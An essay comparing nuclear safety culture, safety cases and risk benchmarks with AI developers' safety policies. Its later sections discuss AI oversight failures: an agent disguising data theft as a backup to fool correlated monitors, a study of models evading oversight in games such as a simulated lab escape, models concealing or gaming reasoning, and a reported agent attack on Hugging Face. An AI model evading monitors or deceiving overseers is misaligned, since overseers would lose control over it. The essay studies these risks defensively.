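The pause letter set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but there was no agreed way to measure a model's power before training it. Superintelligence is even harder to define. A company can postpone one of its own training runs without defining either. However, Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as capability.

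The biggest difference between these cases is who had the power to stop the work. Amodei and Altman could order their companies to stop, while the 2023 signatories could only ask, as Szilard did in 1945. Irving's criticism is strongest on this point, because a company that owns its chips and employs its researchers can stop without anyone's permission. But it can't make its rivals stop, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law. Amodei therefore says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

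Frontier AI is extremely valuable, so giving it up would cost much more than giving up recombinant DNA would have in 1974, when no company had built a business on the technique. A delay of a few weeks costs far less than abandoning a product, which may be why AI companies have managed only short halts. Developers also have no obvious substitute for training. The three governments that banned atmospheric nuclear tests could move them underground, but a developer that wants a more capable model has to train one, and smaller experiments can replace only some of that work.

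Experts in the 2024 survey were split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress, and this disagreement makes a voluntary halt fragile because any company that doubts the danger can continue. Nobody penalises a company for breaking a pause, and rivals can advance during one. Outsiders can see a released model but not the training that produced it. The conditions for resuming depend on the company's own judgement, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had met its standard in January or had only become impatient.

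Judging by earlier cases, a long voluntary halt across the whole AI industry looks unlikely. Experts could agree quickly after a serious accident, but the problems of enforcement, rivalry and detection would remain.

### Closer to physics or to biology

AI most resembles physics in its rivalry between states. Physicists feared Germany and then the Soviet Union, and American officials now fear China. In both fields, some of the people who warned of the danger also helped create it. Szilard pressed for an American bomb partly because Germany might build one, and Amodei gives a similar reason for refusing to stop developing AI. The public alarm of 2026 is also closer to the alarm over nuclear fallout than to Asilomar, because both followed harm that people outside the field could see.

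Like the biologists in 1974, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of their work for a limited time while they improved their precautions. But the biologists asked everyone to stop the same experiments at once, and by all accounts everyone did. The AI companies stopped different things at different times, so each lost some ground to competitors and the field as a whole hardly slowed down.

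Physics and biology had less private money at stake when their scientists first asked for restraint than AI does now. The atomic scientists answered to governments, and most of the biologists worked in universities. A frontier AI developer that delays a model has to explain the delay to shareholders. This makes it harder for the company to stop, but it also means that the people making the decision can be sued, regulated and inspected. Governments found it much easier to impose such controls on the owners of nuclear power stations than on Stalin's weapons program.

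## What safety culture means in nuclear power

American nuclear power stations had a regulator and many rules long before anyone spoke of safety culture. The term comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA. INSAG first used the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but didn't explain exactly what it meant. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known in the industry as INSAG-4.

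In nuclear power, safety culture has been defined as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". Because the attention depends on the significance, staff don't have to treat every fault as an emergency. They can leave a broken lamp in the car park for later but must deal with a broken valve in the cooling system right away. Managers contribute to the culture through staffing, training and rewards, and people at every level do so through how they respond.

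INSAG expected plant managers to answer its description of safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added questions to test that claim, such as whether staff follow a procedure even when they know a quicker way.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a definition in 2011 under which a safety culture results when leaders and staff commit themselves to "emphasize safety over competing goals" (*Safety Culture Common Language*). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) adds that safety should not be the only factor in a decision but should get proper emphasis.

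### Records, rules and security

A good safety record doesn't prove that a plant has a strong safety culture. Severe accidents are so rare that a careless operator can go decades without one. Managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regarded the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a good performer until 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a hole most of the way through the lid of its reactor vessel.

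Staff in a strong safety culture obey the rules, but safety culture requires more than obedience. INSAG thought good practices were insufficient if people carried them out mechanically. A technician can complete every line of a checklist without noticing that the pump is making a strange noise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in a brochure that it did not develop its list of cultural traits for inspection purposes.

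Security is about deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage, and the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* defines a separate culture for it. Safety and security can conflict. A locked door keeps intruders out but may delay an operator in an emergency, and safety staff want to share information about a weakness that security staff want to keep secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks plants to plan for both together so that neither harms the other.

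### What people do in a strong culture

American companies and the NRC once used different terms for safety culture, which confused plant staff. At public workshops between 2011 and 2013, they agreed on ten broad traits and 40 detailed attributes. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) sets them out.

A questioning attitude means looking for what might be wrong before starting a job. INSAG suggests that workers ask themselves whether they understand the task, whether anything is unusual today, what could go wrong and what they would do if it did. These questions become automatic for routine jobs, but for new ones workers should think them through and follow a written procedure.

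Under INPO's standard, conservative decision-making means that people who want to take an action must first show that it is safe, and others can stop it without proving it unsafe. Staff should also prefer the prudent choice to one that the rules merely allow.

Stop authority is the recognised right of a worker or unit to halt an operation for safety reasons without being penalised. INPO describes it as a duty as well as a right. When control-room operators face unexpected or uncertain conditions, managers expect them to put the plant in a safe state, and senior leaders are supposed to support them afterwards.

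Staff also report near misses and their own mistakes, including those that did no harm. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as something to learn from. It still allowed them to punish gross negligence or repeated failures, but warned that punishment must not encourage people to hide mistakes. INPO wants plants to give staff a way to raise concerns without going through their own managers. In 1996, after managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut retaliated against whistleblowers, the NRC started asking for a workplace where people can speak freely.

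Staff judge leaders by what they reward and how they spend their time. INSAG advised companies not to base bonuses on output alone, and told managers to talk to staff who are worried about delaying a restart for safety reasons. Participants at an NRC workshop in 2010 also recommended realistic schedules. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) advise starting any culture change with how managers behave and make decisions.

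### Two deaths in the weapons programme

Nuclear scientists did not always work this way. At Los Alamos, physicists placed materials around a piece of plutonium by hand to test how close it was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. The materials reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, which raised *k*.

On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium core without a colleague to help him. His instruments showed that the next brick would start a runaway reaction. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the pile. He took the pile apart by hand, but died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

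The laboratory tightened its rules, which now required at least two people at such experiments. Nine months later, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment on the same core, with seven others in the room. He lowered half a beryllium shell over the plutonium, using a screwdriver instead of the usual spacers to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the shell away, which probably saved the others, and died nine days later. He had followed the rule against working alone, but none of the others stopped him. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and had scientists operate the equipment from a distance.

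### Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The same kind of valve stuck open in the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Both plants had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, and at both the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send new instructions to every plant that used its reactors. The company had still not sent them when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

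The operators there had learned to worry about having too much water. Their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that controls its pressure. But the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. Their training simulator could not reproduce this situation.

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident criticised the operators' training, the industry's failure to learn from earlier events, and a widespread belief that plants were already safe enough. In INPO's terms, the main failure was in continuous learning. A separate inquiry for the NRC concluded that the chief weaknesses were "not hardware problems, they are management problems" (quoted in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*).

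### Chernobyl

The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had switched off several protective systems, and they continued the test even though the reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level. In 1986 INSAG relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules.

In 1992 the panel revised its view, giving much more weight to the reactor's design, in particular to control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. Designers had learned of this during a test at another plant in 1983 but had not made the danger clear to operators. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* attributes the lack of safety culture to designers, manufacturers, ministries and regulators as well as operators. The operators lacked a questioning attitude, and the people above them failed to deal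 with a known problem or communicate it.

Looking beyond individual blame was an important change for other industries too. Blackett (2025) writes in *Learning from Safety Culture to Optimise Cybersecurity Culture* that many of them used to blame incidents almost entirely on individuals, whom they demoted or dismissed. The underlying faults remained, so the same kinds of accident happened again.

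### Davis-Besse

Control rods enter a reactor vessel through metal tubes in its lid. At Davis-Besse some of these tubes cracked, and cooling water containing boric acid leaked onto the steel lid. Rust from the lid clogged air filters, which staff replaced repeatedly without finding where the rust came from. They also left old acid deposits on the lid. In March 2002 workers found a hole in the lid about 15 centimetres deep, where only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water.

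In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to make the Davis-Besse plant shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner wait until February. The owner's own investigation found that managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum that the rules required. The NRC counts weaknesses in safety culture among the root causes, and its own review found that the agency had failed to follow up earlier warnings. The main failures were therefore in conservative decision-making and in finding and fixing problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists names Davis-Besse and Millstone as plants where workers who raised problems were ignored or even punished.

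### Fukushima

In 2008 engineers at TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were built for a wave of about 6 metres. Managers asked for more research instead of raising the defences. In March 2011 a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the plant and knocked out most of its power supplies, and three reactor cores melted.

The Japanese parliament's investigators called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. Managers had not made a conservative decision, and the regulators had not challenged them. INPO draws the narrower lesson that companies should thoroughly assess extreme events that are hypothetical but credible.

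In the English edition of the parliamentary report, the investigators' chairman also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority. This explanation is too broad, since it would also apply to Onagawa, another Japanese plant, which was closer to the earthquake and survived, partly because its owner had built it on higher ground.

### A doubtful reading

Suppose an operator at a nuclear plant sees one evening that cooling water may be leaking from a pipe inside the reactor building. The estimated leak rate has risen from its usual 0.1 gallons a minute to 0.6, but a second instrument shows no change. The plant's licence allows leaks of up to 1 gallon a minute from unknown sources. The plant produces 1,000 megawatts, and electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour, so each day of shutdown would cost $1.2 million in lost sales.

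In a strong culture, the operator tells the shift supervisor about the reading at once. They treat it as real until they can show it is wrong, and check it against humidity, radiation and how much water the system has needed. They agree to shut down if the reading reaches 0.8 or if nobody can explain it by morning. The plant manager asks what they need. By morning they have no explanation, so they shut down and find that the instrument was faulty. The manager thanks the operator anyway, and the plant reports the fault so that others can check their instruments.

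In a weak culture, the operator remembers that managers questioned a colleague for days after a shutdown that proved unnecessary. He writes the number in the log. The supervisor says it is within the limit and wants proof of a leak before he disturbs anyone. The operator passes the reading on to the next shift, and a week later everyone considers 0.6 normal. Maintenance staff plan to look at it during the next refueling shutdown.

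Nobody in the weak culture has broken a rule. If the instrument was faulty, waiting has saved the company money, and its staff will be more willing to wait next time. At Davis-Besse, too, the measured leakage stayed within the licence limit while acid ate through the reactor's lid.

Shutting down a reactor is not always the safer choice, because it puts stress on equipment and the electricity grid may need the power. But in a strong safety culture, staff who wanted to keep the reactor running would argue for that openly and on safety grounds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that people at every level face their own versions of this conflict between safety and production, and look to leaders to learn which should come first.

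### What a survey of American plants found

Morrow and colleagues used a survey to test whether plants with stronger safety cultures perform better. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owns the survey data. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to answer questions online, and 48 per cent of the 6,333 people invited replied. The researchers kept 2,876 responses from 63 sites, which made up 97 per cent of the sites operating in the United States.

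Staff rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers reduced the original 110 questions to 60 and grouped them under nine aspects of culture. They then compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

The table shows the correlations for the overall score. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means sites with higher scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real link.

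| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Complaints to the NRC by people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to cultural themes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that the NRC thought the site was handling poorly | −0.23 | −0.26* |
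| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the study's 22 comparisons between culture and performance, 13 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. If culture and performance were unrelated, about one significant result would be expected. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent of one another, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The links are moderate, with each pair of measures sharing about 7 to 20 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation).

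Some of the measures are partly about culture. NRC inspectors decide which findings to link to cultural themes, and staff who distrust their managers are likely both to complain and to give low scores. Unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they don't depend much on anyone's opinion of the culture. Both were linked to the overall score in each year.

The researchers also tested all nine aspects of culture together. These accounted for between 23 and 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures, but nine factors will fit 63 sites fairly well even by chance. After the standard correction for this, they accounted for 6 per cent or less of the variation in every 2011 NRC measure except complaints, where the figure was 39 per cent.

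The study cannot show that culture caused the results. Staff may have given their plant lower scores because it had just had several shutdowns. Plants with problems in one year also tend to have them in the next, and the simple correlations do not adjust for this. The researchers acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish cause and call for repeated surveys.

Nearly everyone surveyed agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average score of 6.54 out of 7, and their answers had little connection with most performance measures. Sites that scored higher on having a questioning attitude, however, had fewer complaints in both years.

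### The British inventory

Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned a new survey of safety culture from the University of Manchester. Shaw (2023), the inspector who led the project for the regulator, writes in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* that some earlier measures lacked strong validity, so they may not have measured what they were meant to.

*Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* describes how Siegl, Clarke and colleagues developed a survey of safety culture. They interviewed staff and experts, and asked some people to think aloud as they answered draft questions. They tested the survey on 952 people at eight of the country's 17 licensed organisations, then on 3,480 people at 15 of them in April 2023. The final version has 60 questions about senior leaders, line managers, engagement, accountability, challenge and reporting.

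On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the industry 4.40 for willingness to challenge but only 3.44 for accountability. They also believed more strongly that line managers practise what they preach (4.28) than that senior leaders do (3.59). Even confident workers and line managers may therefore doubt that the senior leaders who set budgets will support a shutdown.

To compare survey scores with safety performance, the team had 67 of the regulator's inspectors rate the organisations on 11 indicators. It decided against using accident data because serious events were too rare and organisations recorded minor ones differently. A plant that encourages reporting can look worse in such data than one whose staff keep quiet. Organisations with above-average ratings from the inspectors scored higher on all six parts of the survey.

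This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only 15 organisations, and inspectors may have based their ratings partly on the same visible habits that staff described. Survey answers accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how staff rated their organisation's safety performance, but the same people gave both sets of answers, so anyone who was generally pleased with their employer would tend to score both highly. The results come from a single round, so they do not show whether a high score leads to fewer incidents later.

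### Is the idea circular?

Critics can object that investigators apply the label "safety culture" after an accident. Knowing that a plant failed, they look for bad attitudes, find some, and conclude that the attitudes caused the failure. With ten traits and 40 attributes to choose from, they will nearly always find one that fits. They seldom check how many plants had the same bad habits but no accident. *Safety Culture* (Sorensen, 2002), a review for the NRC's advisory committee, could describe the importance of culture to safety only as a widespread belief.

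This objection applies to the accident histories. When INSAG changed its account of Chernobyl, it kept the idea of safety culture but applied it to many more people. Because the concept fits both accounts so easily, it does little to help anyone choose between them. The record of ignored warnings is stronger evidence, because the Babcock & Wilcox memo and TEPCO's calculation both predate the accidents.

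Researchers can partly answer the objection by measuring culture first and performance later. Morrow and colleagues did this when they compared culture scores from 2010 with performance in 2011. For several measures, the scores were unrelated to later performance, but the study still shows that the idea can be tested and has some predictive value. It does not show that a better score prevents meltdowns. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, so researchers have to study smaller problems and assume that their causes are similar to those of meltdowns.

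A better test would be to survey the same plants every year, allow for their earlier performance, and check whether plants that deliberately changed their culture improved more than the rest. Without such evidence, a culture score is more useful as a reason to look closely at a plant than as proof that it is safe. If regulators rewarded high scores, staff would have a reason to give flattering answers. INPO tells leaders to watch trends rather than absolute scores, and Siegl and colleagues advise organisations to use their survey alongside interviews and other evidence.

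## Proving safety in advance: safety cases, layered defences and numerical limits

Before a company may run a reactor, it has to demonstrate to a regulator that the plant is safe. If the regulator remains unconvinced, it can refuse the licence without proving that the plant is dangerous. The demonstration has to cover engineering questions that a survey of attitudes can't answer, such as whether a cooling pump is big enough.

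British engineers call the written demonstration a safety case, and American companies submit a similar document called a safety analysis report. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An operator might claim that the emergency pumps will start when needed and offer monthly test records as evidence. It must then argue that a pump that starts in a routine test would also start in hot steam during an accident. This argument linking the evidence to the claim is often the weakest part of a safety case.

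### From hazards to a number

Engineers usually work through five steps:

1. They list everything that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a power cut or an earthquake. These are initiating events.
2. They choose design-basis accidents, which the plant must survive even under pessimistic assumptions. A standard one is the sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe while one piece of safety equipment is also out of action. American rules say the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 1,204 °C throughout.
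3. They add protective layers, so that no single failure causes a disaster. This is defence in depth. The fuel tubes, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building all hold in radioactive material, while shutdown and emergency cooling systems protect those barriers. Evacuation plans cover the case in which everything else fails.
4. They calculate the risk that remains, using the frequency of each initiating event and the chance that each layer fails. This is probabilistic risk assessment.
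5. They compare the result with a limit. If it is too high, they change the design and calculate again.

American regulators relied mainly on design-basis accidents until 1975, when a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT completed the first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear power stations. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated the hearings on emergency cooling. In 1978 a review panel endorsed the method but said the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its support for the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later was in effect a small leak. The study had been more useful for ranking the dangers than for estimating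 their probability.

### The American benchmarks

The NRC uses two numerical benchmarks for nuclear power stations.

| Benchmark | What it counts | Limit for each reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Accidents in which the fuel overheats and suffers serious damage | 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years |
| Large early release frequency | Accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away | 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years |

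Both figures stand in for a broader goal, set in 1986, that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying from cancer. An American's chance of accidental death was then about 1 in 2,000 a year, so a plant could add at most 1 in 2 million a year. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States requires reactors to meet the core damage figure. This is slightly too strong, because the NRC treats the figure as a benchmark for decisions, not as a legal limit on every plant.

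The benchmarks apply to one reactor at a time. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met the first benchmark, the country could expect a damaged core about once a century. Neither benchmark measures lost homes or contaminated land, which can be much of the harm from an accident. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes after the Fukushima accident, though few if any died from radiation. The benchmarks also exclude sabotage, because nobody can calculate how often someone will attack a plant.

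The operating record is a useful check on calculated accident frequencies. The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five cores, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. One of the five was in a reactor of a flawed Soviet design, and three were at a Japanese plant with inadequate sea defences. The record therefore doesn't disprove the American calculations, but it is a good reason not to treat their results as measurements.

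### Why two layers can be worth less than they seem

Suppose an initiating event, such as a loss of normal cooling, happens 0.1 times a year at an imaginary plant. Two protective layers stand between it and an accident, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If their failures are independent, the accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the first layer's failures also disable the second, perhaps because both depend on the same power cable. In the other 95 per cent, the second layer still fails once in 100 times. The frequency becomes

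0.1 × 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006 a year,

or six times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If the plant has five such initiating events, the total is 0.00005 a year with independent layers, which is within the core damage benchmark, and 0.0003 with the shared cause, which is three times over it.

| Protection | Accidents a year from one initiating event |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.00001 |
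| Two layers, 5% of failures shared | 0.00006 |
| Three layers, all disabled by the same shared cause | 0.00005 |
| Two layers, 1% of failures shared | 0.00002 |
| Two layers, 50% of failures shared | 0.0005 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, whereas separating the two existing layers cuts it by two-thirds. The American nuclear industry learned the danger of shared weaknesses in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire. It burned through cables that served several safety systems and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling.

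AI developers can make the same mistake with software. One AI monitor might check each action before an agent takes it, while another reviews the record of the whole task afterwards. If both monitors run on the same model, they were trained on the same data and probably share many blind spots. An agent that disguises data theft as a routine backup may fool both. The shared fraction could then be far above 5 per cent, and at 50 per cent the second monitor would add little protection.

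The calculation also assumes that failures are accidental. A pump may break by accident, but a human attacker or a capable AI agent might look for ways to disable the backup too. Developers can reduce the overlap between safeguards by using monitors based on different models and adding protections that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as physically disconnecting a computer from the internet.

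### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told a small group of physicists at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the work on chain reactions. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had made some unlikely assumptions.

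Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, since the fire could spread only if gains exceeded losses. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more easily than seemed likely. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

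The report gives no probability of disaster. The figure people usually quote comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton and wrote in 1959 that he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, saying that ignition had been impossible and so there was never a probability to discuss. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as less than three in 100,000, which is ten times Buck's number.

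Bethe's certainty depended on the argument having no serious mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, pointed out in 2010 that the total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety argument rules out disaster completely if it is sound, but one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and disaster follows in one flawed case in 100. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, however reassuring the physics looks. Weapons designers made a serious error of this type about the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb.

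### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They wanted AI developers to estimate it, as the atomic physicists had supposedly estimated their own risk. They attempted an estimate themselves for a plan in which a trusted AI model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied together the chances of success at each step.

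To estimate those chances, they had language models play four games in which one side tried to evade oversight. They used a rating system like the one in chess and considered a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed ranged from 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from a laboratory to 51.7 per cent in a debate before an AI judge.

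These results show that current methods of oversight fall well short of a reactor's protective layers, but they are not an estimate of the Compton constant. The games were simple, and the researchers had told the models to be deceptive. The researchers also warn that failures at different steps may be linked, which would make it unreliable to multiply their probabilities.

Their most useful addition is to account for repetition. If the chance of losing control is *p* each time a developer relies on this method, the chance of keeping control through *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a round, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 rounds, which would take 23 years with a new generation of models every four months. At 10 per cent a round, it would fall to half in a little over two years. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover both the risk from each model and how often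 developers build new ones.

### What capability thresholds set

Most frontier developers manage severe risks through capability thresholds. A threshold describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and the developer must add safeguards if it finds that its model can do it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies of this general type. OpenAI's policy can be compared step by step with the nuclear method.

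Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Other dangers, including models that undermine their own safeguards, stay in a research category until they meet these criteria. Requiring a hazard to be measurable would seem odd to a nuclear engineer, because a plant operator can't leave earthquakes out of its safety case on the grounds that they are hard to predict.

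Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could open up new ones. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The thresholds describe what a model could do but not how likely the harm is, much as an inventory of radioactive material describes what a reactor could release.

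**Layered defences.** OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for those at the Critical level. When it decided in August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, it extended close monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that if an alert suggests a serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activities it covers. Pausing when in doubt is the kind of conservative decision-making that nuclear operators try to teach.

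AI practice differs from nuclear practice in how it treats remaining risk and the limit on it. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no failure rate for a safeguard, no accident frequency, and no maximum for either. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers then have to show that they meet the standard. AI companies mostly set their own standards, and describe only loosely what would trigger a response and what the response would be.

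Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed thresholds common to all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to prove it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross one. Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity thresholds would still measure capability rather than risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

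### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

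The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that it doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. This guards against a common-cause failure, because a model that conceals its reasoning could defeat every monitor that relies on reading that reasoning.

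Under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The quality of the case would count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. These rules are sound, but they give a veto only to employees of the company that wants the model.

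The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers released models and some risks from internal use. By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

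*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) helps to explain why the later stages are harder. It distinguishes arguments that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe from arguments that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would not use its abilities that way. Companies could rely on the first argument while models were weak, but OpenAI can hardly do so for cybersecurity after deciding that Astra might be Critical.

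The remaining arguments depend on one another. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors now examining OpenAI's models, plans to test: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, tough tests don't provoke such behaviour, no model has attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors would miss that reasoning, a clean record of internal use proves very little.

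### Khlaaf's criticism and affirmative safety

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, thinks AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objects to equating alignment with safety, because a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still hurt people. She also argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without specifying where and how people will use it, because the possible uses are too numerous. She proposes defining the conditions in which a system may operate and assessing it for those, an approach taken from self-driving cars.

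This objection is strong against safety claims about a chatbot that anyone may use for anything, but weaker against a safety case for a training run, where the developer decides which tools the model has and what its computers can connect to.

In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute wrote that AI companies and safety organisations had replaced established methods with ill-defined ones and taken over the public's decision about how much danger to accept. Özcan's comparison with other industries supports their point about who sets the limits. The accusation that safety organisations want weaker standards is harder to support, since some of them have asked for nuclear-style rules.

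*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, makes such a request. It would require a company developing high-risk AI to present a positive case that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator, rather than just report that it had found no danger. Technical evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and the way the company trained it. Companies would also have to show good information security, a healthy safety culture and the capacity to respond to an emergency. The proposal fills the two gaps in capability thresholds by adding a limit and putting a regulator in charge of it instead of the developer. But the regulator would still have to choose the number, and developers don't yet have reliable ways to show that they meet it.

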